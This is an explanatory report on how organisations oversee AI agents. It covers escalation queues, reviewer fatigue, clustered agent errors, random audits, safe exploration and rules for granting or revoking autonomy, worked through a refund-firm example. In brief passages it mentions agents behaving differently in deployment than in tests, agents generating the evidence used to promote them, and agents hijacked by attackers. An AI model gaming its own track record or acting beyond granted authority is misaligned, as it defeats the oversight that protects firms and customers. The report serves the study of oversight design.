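Under its 1% limit on the autonomous error rate, the refund firm must escalate at least 1,167 requests a day. If drift doubles the error rate in every band on one day in five, the minimum rises to 2,429 on those days and averages about 1,420 over all days. A staff that can handle 1,400 requests a day would fall further behind over time, even though it has time to spare on normal days. With capacity for 1,500, the queue would not grow indefinitely, but each day of drift would leave a backlog of 929 requests, which would take nearly three normal days to clear.

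Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation. The policy's average cost was 26.05, compared with 58.37 for a fixed threshold, and it cut severe errors from 40.85% to 2.54%. A policy that responded to the queue but not to drift cost 27.00, with 4.65% severe errors. However, the fixed threshold was poorly chosen. Its average queue of 0.22 tasks implies that it escalated only about 3% of tasks. A standard queueing calculation suggests that, with the same staff and costs, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would escalate 42% of tasks and cost about 23, less than the policy presented as optimal. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much a moving threshold reduces costs.

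Delay can make review useless long before the queue grows without limit. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. If a single reviewer needs two minutes per case on average, queueing theory gives an expected wait of 8 minutes at 80% of capacity and 38 minutes at 95%. If a payment became final after 15 minutes, a reviewer at 95% of capacity would reach about two thirds of cases too late. The organisation would then have to add staff, change which cases it escalates, or block the action by default.

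Busy reviewers may also skip some outputs. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one output delays all the others, so a reviewer with a long queue checks only the outputs that look most likely to be wrong. The firm's records could still list every output as reviewed.

### Fatigue and disagreement

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models reviewers whose accuracy changes as they work. Its method, FALCON, decides whether to escalate each case based on the case itself and how many the reviewer has already handled, and it keeps the reviewer's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. The simulated reviewers warm up and then tire, so on one set of images their accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and falls towards 40–50%. FALCON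 can therefore send a hard image to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the model late in the session.

On four sets of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than earlier methods, whatever share of decisions was made autonomously. The general form of the fatigue curves is based on psychological research, but the curves do not come from measurements of people doing these tasks.

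In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan applies the idea to the 125 agent actions from the test of reviewer agreement. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
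|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The least harm occurs when the gate escalates 64–72% of actions. If it escalates fewer, it allows too many dangerous actions, and if it escalates more, the reviewer tires and approves too many. But this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan stresses. With C at 25, the reviewer's catch rate reaches its floor after 65 reviews, and from then on the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions. The result also depends on having one reviewer. If three people with a C of 50 shared the 125 actions, none of them would tire, and escalating everything would stop every dangerous action.

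The three reviewers whose moderate agreement Turan measured (the Fleiss' kappa of 0.52) were also simulated, with a language model playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. The cautious and compliance-focused reviewers agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.71). The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47) and called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's own label on 74% of actions.

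Real reviewers may agree more or less than this. If they disagree as much, whether an action goes ahead will depend partly on who is on duty. Hiring more reviewers would relieve fatigue, but it would not settle what counts as risky. To settle that, the organisation needs a written rule that all reviewers apply.

### When a person should take back control

An agent's errors may come in clusters, because a wrong claim early in a task stays in its working record and can mislead later steps. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

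current incident rate = baseline rate + a fading contribution from each past incident

If each incident directly triggers 0.5 others on average, each spontaneous incident leads to an average of two incidents in total, including itself. If a supervisor's checks cut the 0.5 to 0.25, the total falls to about 1.3. In the model's simulations, checks reduce only the risk added by past incidents, so they are most useful soon after an incident.

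Two collections of agent records support the idea that incidents cluster. In both, a model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model given the same information without those incidents. The coding records provide limited evidence, since the 78 test sessions contained only 52 incidents, and their labels are provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because an unusually difficult task could cause several.

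The supervisor in the model can either direct the work, choosing how much to check, or let the agent work alone. Human direction carries a higher penalty, and each handover adds another. Yan and colleagues trained a policy for this choice by trial and error in a simulator. In an example run, the policy became more likely to hand control to the human after incidents, and more likely to return it to the agent the longer a quiet period lasted.

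The policy scored −93.6 on an index combining quality, risk and cost when the agent started in control, compared with −98.1 when the agent stayed in control throughout. When the person started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the person stayed in control throughout.

The best amount of human control depended heavily on the strength of clustering and the fixed cost of human control. When the agent started in control, the person was in charge for 0.9% of the time with clustering at half its baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost by two thirds cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A firm would therefore need good estimates of both before using such a policy.

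The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident immediately. If detection were slow, a cluster of incidents could grow before anyone intervened. The policy controls only the probability of a handover in each period, not its exact moment, so a firm would still need a separate emergency stop.

### Making review count

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions can make better use of their limited attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands, although the 39% is not a catch rate, because users also reject safe plans that aren't what they want. Reviewers can also see from a plan what the commands are for.

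*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) raises plan approval as a possible solution for general-purpose agents, whose activities nobody can list in advance. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, so the gate still has to compare each command with the plan and escalate any departure.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a submission to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

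Standing rules worked badly in the study of the simulated assistant. Yan had a third group set one rule each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group set 114 of the 140 rules to have the assistant ask each time. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. When an out-of-bounds action reached them, they approved it 67% of the time.

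A prompt should also show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also make clear whether the user could recover from the action.

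Firms need to record the system's own answers separately from the corrected ones. In one of Azevedo's examples, a system is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final output is right. A manager who saw only the 90% might cut the reviews that raised it from 67%.

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors in routine oversight, rotating reviewers between tasks, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. Reid and colleagues suggest also testing whether reviewers can reconstruct what happened in a sample of completed work and identify where someone could have intervened.

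Suppose the refund firm's staff approve or reject the model's proposals, and the firm plants 100 wrong proposals a month among the 35,000 that staff review. If staff catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. At an 80% catch rate, staff would miss around 31 of the model's roughly 157 real errors among the 1,167 requests escalated each day. Any correct proposals that staff wrongly reject would add to the errors. The firm could compare accuracy on quiet and busy days, and at the start and end of shifts, to see how quickly it falls as the workload grows. The planted errors must include subtle ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high. The firm also needs a safeguard that cancels any planted refund that staff approve.

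## Learning where automation is safe when outcomes are hidden

Reviewers stop some errors and supply most of the right answers the firm can learn from. The firm seldom learns whether an autonomous decision was right, so automating more requests leaves it with less evidence about whether automating them was a good idea.

### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the known outcome or right answer for a past case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases got one. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses bail as its example and describes the problem as pervasive beyond criminal justice.

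A model trained on such records estimates something narrower than its users may think. They want P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given the recorded facts X. The model learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the same probability among only the cases where the human decision D made the outcome visible (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

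These probabilities can differ widely when the person who decided knew something the records omit. Suppose the refund firm's staff phoned 1,000 customers who had reported missing parcels. They paid 900 of the claims, and 18 of those (2%) later proved fraudulent. They refused the other 100 because the callers' stories were inconsistent, and 60 of those were fraudulent. The records contain the parcel details but not the phone calls, so a model trained on the paid claims would put the risk at 2%. If it then paid all such claims, 7.8% of its payments would go to fraudsters. Testing the model on the paid claims would also give 2%, so the test would not reveal the problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information distorts both the predictions and the evaluation.

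The usual correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition often fails because people decide the clearest cases the same way every time. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may include no similar defendant who was free before trial.

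De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County that receives more than 15,000 calls a year. The records showed whether a child was later placed outside the home only for cases that call workers had sent for investigation. The researchers filled some of the gaps by assuming that a case was harmless if call workers would almost never have investigated it. This made little difference on the real data, where few calls were that clear-cut. In a partly simulated version, a model trained only on cases with known outcomes did badly on clear-cut cases, and testing it only on cases with known outcomes could not detect this. The method assumes that experts are right whenever they agree, so it would copy any prejudice they all shared.

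Disagreement between experts can also reveal some of the hidden outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on studies of courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, and their outcomes show what happens in borderline cases. But outcomes remain hidden for defendants whom every judge would detain.

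According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a single reliable estimate requires two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, which ones get labeled must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have a real chance of being labeled. If the human decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacks, the data may only narrow the estimate to a range.

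Unlike a court, the refund firm can easily make those assumptions true by sending each autonomous decision to an auditor with a fixed probability. Every kind of autonomous decision then has a chance of being labeled, and only the random draw determines which ones are.

### Random audits and the price of learning

Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm uses random reviews to learn which rules to trust. It starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which either answers or escalates a request. For each new request, it compares the rules that have never made an error in a reviewed case.

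If all these surviving rules agree, the system does what they recommend. If they disagree, it sends the request to a person with probability p, and otherwise uses one of their answers. After each random review, it deletes every rule that answered wrongly but keeps those that would have escalated the request.

The method needs no reviews when the surviving rules agree, because the theory assumes that at least one rule never errs. The rule that escalates everything guarantees that this assumption holds. An error-free rule always survives, so any answer the surviving rules all give must be right.

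A random review catches, with probability p, each error that a faulty rule makes, so the rule makes about 1/p errors before it is caught. Over T requests, the random reviews add at most about pT escalations. The table shows the averages for one faulty rule and 10,000 requests, which is a day's work for the refund firm.

| Review probability p | Errors before exposure | Extra reviews, at most |
|---|---|---|
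| 0.25% | 400 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 25 | 400 |

At p = 1%, a faulty rule still has a 5% chance of making about 300 errors before anyone catches it. With N faulty rules, the total can reach roughly N/p. If the cases come from an unchanging population, a refined version of the algorithm makes far fewer errors when N is large, because its errors grow only with the logarithm of N.

More generally, for any μ between 0 and 1, keeping mistakes to about T^μ over T requests requires about T^(1−μ) more escalations than the error-free rule on the list that escalates least. For 10,000 requests, μ = 1/2 gives about 100 mistakes and 100 extra escalations, and μ = 1/4 gives about 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra escalations. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate, even if the cases come from an unchanging population.

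A safe kind of request and a slightly unsafe one look the same until someone has checked enough of them. Suppose the model either always gets a certain kind of request right or gets it wrong one time in 100. If the firm reviews 50 of these requests, it has about a 60% chance of finding no errors even if the error rate is 1%. If it then automates the next 10,000, it can expect 100 errors at that rate. Reviewing several hundred would probably show whether the model makes errors, but if it was always right, the firm would have escalated all of them unnecessarily.

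The theorem assumes that reviewers are right. If staff err 2% of the time, a perfect rule has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 reviews, because one wrong verdict deletes it permanently. In their tests, the researchers had no perfect rule among the 600 candidates, so they deleted a rule only when its errors exceeded an allowance. With a tolerance of 1%, a rule could make six errors in 400 reviews and survive. On photographs and gas-sensor readings, this version came close to the best trade-offs achievable with all the right answers known in advance. The proof does not cover this version, however, and without a perfect rule among the candidates, the remaining rules can all be wrong on the same request. A firm that uses this method should therefore also audit some requests on which the rules agree.

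*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) adds an explicit error limit. In its example, a hospital either tests a patient for a disease or predicts the result from symptoms such as fever and low blood oxygen. The method tests patients whose predicted risk is too close to 50%, with a margin for uncertainty in its estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the overall error rate stays at or below α at every moment. The method needs more tests than a hospital that knew the true risks from the start, but the number of extra tests grows only about as fast as √T, where T is the number of patients.

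That efficiency comes from assuming that risk follows a logistic formula, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability. Under this assumption, tests on uncertain patients also reveal the risk for untested patients. If the formula were wrong for patients who look clearly healthy, the method might never detect the error. Baharav and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

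### Learning how far to trust a language model

The strongest recent result for language models comes from *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that has to learn how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. The model answers each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers is its confidence. The system either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. It learns the right answer only for questions it sends, and only after they have waited in the expert's queue.

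Simply estimating the accuracy at each confidence level from the labels so far, and acting on that estimate, can lock in a mistake. Suppose answers at one level are right 70% of the time, and the firm should accept only levels above 75%. The first label has a 70% chance of being "correct", which would make the estimate 100%. The system would then accept every answer at that level and get no more labels to correct the estimate.

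Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower bound on accuracy. With their formula and a planned run of 100,000 questions, a level would need 49 correct labels in a row to clear a 75% threshold. Their method also adjusts the threshold to the queue, so a busy expert gets fewer review requests.

The experiments measured each method's regret, its extra loss relative to a policy that knew the accuracy at every confidence level from the start. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models' confidence was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small Qwen models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that took the confidence scores at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method, a less cautious variant of the main algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, taking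 it at face value was competitive over 100,000 questions. The less cautious variant had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset.

If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from 10,000 questions to a million would then raise the bound's leading term by about half. The worst-case bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so it would rise about tenfold.

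The refund firm could not rely on this method alone. The method penalizes errors but does not enforce an error limit, and it assumes that experts are always right and that each level's accuracy never changes. Once the system accepts a level, it gets few or no further labels at that level, so it could miss a later change in accuracy. The firm would still need to audit accepted answers at random.

### Choosing what to audit

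Audits find more errors if they concentrate on suspicious cases. When an AI agent's internal probabilities are hidden, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) looks for suspicious cases by having other, open models score the agent's calls to software tools. One useful signal was disagreement between two scoring models from different families. It ranked a faulty call as more suspicious than a correct one 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Checking the call's format scored only 50% to 51%, because leading models almost always get the format right.

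If the refund firm's suspicion score flagged 500 of the day's 7,500 autonomous decisions, and these contained 20 of the 35 errors, auditing 100 of the flagged decisions would find about four errors. Spreading the other 50 audits over the remaining 7,000 decisions would bring the total to about 4.1 errors a day. If the firm chose all 150 audits at random, it would find 0.7 a day.

But the audits now over-represent errors in the suspicious group. To estimate the error rate, the firm has to count each error found in that group as five and each one found in the rest as 140. Finding a single error in the rest then raises that day's estimate sharply, so targeted audits are better for finding and correcting mistakes than for measuring how many remain. If the firm audited only suspicious decisions, it could not measure errors in the rest.

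### Growing a known safe region

Random trials are unacceptable when a single error could crash a robot. Methods for safe exploration start from settings known to be safe and gradually extend the range of settings they try. Sui and colleagues introduced one such method, SafeOpt, in 2015. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to several safety limits at once and used it to tune the controls of a four-rotor drone (*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, 2016).

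SafeOpt needs an initial set of safe settings, which may come from a simulation or expert knowledge and may perform poorly. It runs one of these settings and measures both performance and safety. It uses the measurements to build a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a confidence range for every setting, including untested ones. The range widens with distance from the tested settings.

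The method then works out which untested settings are safe. Let l(a) be the lower confidence bound on the safety margin at a known safe setting a, and let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. A new setting a′ counts as safe if

l(a) − L × (distance from a to a′) ≥ 0

SafeOpt considers the safe settings that could be the best and those whose results could enlarge the safe region, then tests the one it is least certain about. Early on, that setting is usually near the region's boundary. Each good result moves the boundary outwards.

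The refund firm could treat its autonomous share as the setting and the distance below a 1% error rate as the safety margin. Suppose it believes that each extra percentage point of autonomous share raises the autonomous error rate by at most 0.1 points. If audits show with high confidence that the error rate at a 75% share is no more than 0.7%, the firm has a margin of 0.3 points and can try a 78% share. If audits at 78% then show that the rate is no more than 0.75%, it can move to 80.5%. The steps get shorter as the error rate approaches the limit. Because the outcomes are hidden, each step needs a new batch of audits.

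Under its assumptions, SafeOpt guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every setting it tests is safe. It also finds a setting close to the best one it can reach by safe steps, but it will never find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

The guarantee depends on smoothness, meaning that similar settings are similarly safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) explains that such methods need smoothness because otherwise testing one setting gives no information about any other. They also need an initial safe set, because otherwise even the first test may fail. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) simplifies the first stage by testing settings at random within the initial safe set, but it also assumes smoothness.

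Assuming smoothness is often reasonable for a drone's controls, but the assumption can fail for decisions about people or software. Changing one character can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a temporary folder. Two benefit claims that differ only in a birth date may fall under different laws. For the refund firm, the assumption of 0.1 points holds throughout band C and fails in band D. With a looser limit of 1.5% and an upper bound of 1.15% at a 90% share, the assumption would make a 93.5% share look safe, but the true error rate there would be 1.58%.

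For text, closeness usually means distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) lets a system answer a question alone only if its embedding lies in the convex hull of the embeddings of questions to which experts gave the same answer. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The system never errs if the region where each answer is correct has no dents.

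The number of expert answers needed to cover much of the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the embeddings tested had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. A looser version of the method therefore also answers questions that are much closer to one hull than to any other. This version has no guarantee against errors, but it had lower total costs than the three alternatives tested on Quora questions with 1,103 possible answers.

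A safe step can also lead to a state with no safe way back. For example, an AI agent that removes its own access to a database has done no damage yet, but it may be unable to undo a change it left half-finished. The method of Turchetta and colleagues excludes such steps, and it tests safety only where the result matters for the task.

Learning by trial and error fails when errors are irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the algorithm acts alone in situations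 close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in the rest.

### Exploring from a trusted baseline

A firm that can absorb some losses may prefer to limit their total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Its example is a company that wants to try new web pages but can never let revenue fall more than 10% below that of its current page.

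The current page acts as a trusted baseline. If it earns one unit per visitor, each visitor who sees it adds 0.1 units to an exploration allowance. A new page might earn nothing, which would use 0.9 units of the allowance, so nine visits to the old page allow one trial of the new one. As evidence accumulates, the algorithm replaces this worst case with a lower confidence bound on the new page's earnings. Once the bound reaches 0.9, further trials need no allowance.

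By the same calculation, each trial requires many more baseline decisions when errors are more harmful. If a wrong decision could cause a loss of ten units, it would take 109 baseline decisions to offset a single trial.

Wu and colleagues show that alternating between the baseline and trials in this way loses much less reward than building up the whole allowance before learning anything. But *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) finds that such algorithms are often too cautious in practice and stay with the baseline for a very long time.

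A limit on total losses, like a limit on the average error rate, does not protect each customer. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in tasks with several steps, a policy can satisfy a constraint on its long-run average and still perform poorly over the period that matters. The refund firm would also have to check the outcome of every trial because, unlike a website, it does not see the payoff automatically.

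### Cheaper sources of evidence

In shadow running, the model answers live cases while people still make the decisions, so its mistakes harm nobody. The British study that ran software on 63,083 chest X-rays without affecting care worked this way. The refund firm could do the same with band C. Its staff already decide all 1,500 of those requests each day, so the firm could compare the model's answers with theirs on every request without any extra reviews. Staff should not see the model's answer before deciding, or they may copy it.

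Disagreements would overstate the model's error rate if staff are sometimes wrong. If the model made mistakes on 4% of refund-or-refuse decisions and staff independently made mistakes on 2%, they would disagree on 5.8%. A second person could settle those cases, but not the rare ones where the model and staff made the same mistake. Shadow running also can't show how customers would react to the model's decisions, since fraudsters, for example, have no reason to adapt to a gate that does not yet issue refunds.

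Replaying old cases is faster, because a firm can test a new model on a year of records in an afternoon. But the records have selective labels, because they contain only the consequences of what people did at the time. When the model is an agent, the replay stops being informative once the agent departs from the record. If the employee read a file and the agent would have emailed the customer, nobody knows what the customer would have replied.

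A simulator can supply such a reply and lets a firm test dangerous actions without causing harm. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash learned to avoid hidden hazards in small grid worlds from a signal that indicated only whether something was dangerous. In a test of behaviour without supervision, both scored 41, compared with 17 for agents that did not learn from experience. The refund firm gets no such signal about its hidden errors, and a simulator includes only the hazards and reactions its designers thought of.

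Test settings can also differ from real use. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) argues against summarising an agent by a single safety rate, partly because deployed agents usually choose at random among likely outputs. An agent that always picks its most likely output in a test may never take a harmful path that it would occasionally take in use.

Automating reversible actions first provides real-world evidence at lower risk. The refund firm could issue band C refunds as store credit that it can cancel for three days, and audit a random sample before the credit becomes final. Customers would then respond to real decisions, although they may treat credit differently from cash. Cancellation helps only with errors that someone notices in time, and the evidence is of little use for judging actions that nobody can undo.

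*SafeCommit* (2026) points out that systems letting people inspect or reverse an agent's actions still need a rule for when an action, such as a refund, becomes final. Its rule allows an action only if it would be safe in every situation that is plausible given the agent's memory and observations. An agent that can't tell which of two accounts belongs to a customer may therefore draft a refund but not send it.

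## Rules for granting and withdrawing autonomy

A firm needs a rule for deciding how much autonomy the evidence from its audits and trials justifies. Such a rule sets levels of autonomy for each class of action, a test for moving up a level and a trigger for moving back down. The refund firm might let its system send small refunds on its own while staff still approve account closures, and it would then adjust the level for each class based on that class's record.

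### Learning the best level from feedback

Basich and colleagues' competence-aware systems pick the permitted level of autonomy with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for human effort. To find this level, a system estimates how often a person will approve, refuse or override an action at each level, and updates these estimates after each response.

The system can learn about a forbidden level of autonomy only by trying it, so it must first get a person's permission. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They define competence as the level that would have the lowest cost if the system could predict the person's responses perfectly. A supervisor who underrates a robot therefore lowers its competence, whatever the robot can do. The system eventually settles on the lowest-cost level if situations keep recurring, the person responds consistently, and the person would permit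 each step up to that level.

In one simulation, a delivery robot crossing a campus had to learn which roads and doors it could manage without help. The table shows how it carried out its actions on a single repeated route.

| Level of autonomy | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
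| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By the end, after about 275 human responses, the robot was using the most efficient autonomy level in almost every situation it could still reach. With random routes, it needed about 375 responses and 450 episodes to do nearly as well across the whole campus.

In the other simulation, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It learned to do this unsupervised, and found the lowest-cost level for almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses. The learning was efficient, but so few responses are weak evidence of safety. Even 60 favourable responses to the same action would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence, and these responses covered many situations. The method also minimises cost without enforcing an error limit, so a firm with a legal limit would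 have to add one.

A system can also stay at a low level of autonomy because it lacks a relevant fact. For example, if a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell them apart, a person's sensible answers will look random to it. Basich and colleagues planned to use feedback to find such missing facts, and to speed up relearning when a system's abilities change.

### The Digital Apprentice

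Some newer proposals for granting AI agents autonomy require a performance test as well as a person's permission. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own level of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides its conclusions |
| Sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
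| Draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Handles exceptions |

A skill leaves observation once a person authorises it after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, the system divides the skill's outputs into windows and calculates each window's correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The latest rate must be below a fixed maximum and lower than the rate three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person must then authorise the promotion.

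The system automatically lowers a skill's level if the correction rate passes a second limit or if the inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Because the rule requires the correction rate to fall, it would never promote a skill that has never needed a correction. With 100 outputs per window, a skill with a steady 1% correction rate would meet this requirement only about 35% of the time, by chance. Requiring only that the rate not rise would avoid blocking a skill with no corrections.

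Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting errors to test for this. The problem is worse at the autonomous level, where people see only exceptions. Mistakes that nobody notices cannot raise the correction rate, so the demotion trigger also needs random audits.

The promotion and demotion rules are still only a proposal, and no skill moved between levels during Weber and Taneja's pilot. The pilot tested how the system measures and restores quality, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote answers and another scored them. Giving the first model a structured account of a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957.

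### Why safe actions fail promotion tests

A strict promotion test rejects many systems that meet the error limit. Suppose the refund firm automates a class of requests only after 300 audits without an error, which is enough to support a 1% limit. Band A has a true error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, but would pass only 55% of the time. The firm can reject fewer acceptable classes by auditing more cases and allowing a few errors.

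| Audits | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 12 | Over 99% | 79% | 4% |

The firm must choose one of these tests in advance and adjust for how many times it runs the test. Repeating the test or applying it to many classes makes it more likely that an unsafe class will pass by luck.

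Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends first deciding how large a rise in failures would make promotion unacceptable, then calculating how many cases the firm needs to detect it. For rare actions, the firm may never have that many cases. If the refund firm closes three accounts a month for suspected fraud, collecting 300 audited closures would take more than eight years. With a limit of 0.1%, collecting enough would take about 83 years. Jarmak concludes that the record of such an action cannot justify autonomy, even if every case so far has gone well.

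Combining classes would produce cases faster, but evidence from one class might not apply to another. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that an agent can safely replace passwords and keys. A failed restart is usually easy to repeat, but a mistake with the keys can lock out the people who would repair it.

Approval rates are a poor substitute for audited outcomes, though they are easier to collect. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to let an agent take an action without approval once people approve about 95% of cases unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. Claude Code would probably have passed such a test, yet the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. Jarmak would also record what reviewers changed and whether anyone later had to reverse the action. If a reviewer corrects the target of every database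 query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would get every query wrong on its own.

### When the model or its surroundings change

A track record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Jarmak argues that a new model, new instructions or a change to the software around the model reopens the question of whether the system is reliable enough to act alone. This makes promotion even harder for uncommon actions. If the refund firm replaces its model every eight weeks, a class with 50 cases a week spends six weeks collecting 300 audits and has two weeks of autonomy before starting again. A class with 30 cases a week would need ten weeks, so it never qualifies unless the firm can gather some of the evidence by replaying old requests.

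Restarting after every small change would discard useful evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that each grant of authority should list the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the next consequential action. The list covers changes to the task as well as to the agent. A coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it may use the same model and tools, but its mistakes now affect other people.

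An agent's authority can also become outdated even if the agent has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. A severe disruption makes those tests irrelevant, so the system might cut the agent's trading limits or require human approval. It would also reject orders that it had authorised under the old limits but not yet submitted. Shajari tested these rules only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, so the results show that the software can apply the rules, but not that the rules prevent losses.

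### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

Good conduct during a trial shows that an agent may use its authority well, but it does not limit the harm the agent could do later. Zhang and Zhang point out that skill at a task is no evidence of resistance to malicious instructions. The agent may also have produced the test results and work history that its promotion depends on. They therefore separate the authority in use from a ceiling that the user fixes at the start:

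authority in use = authority proposed ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets. The system can reduce the agent's authority at any time and can raise it when the evidence is good enough, but only up to the ceiling. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

Suppose the refund firm sets a ceiling of $200 per refund and 100 refunds a day. Good audits could raise the agent's working limit from $20 to $200. An attacker who took control of the agent could then cost the firm at most $20,000 a day in refunds, even if the audits had been misleading. If good results could remove the limit altogether, the possible loss would have no maximum.

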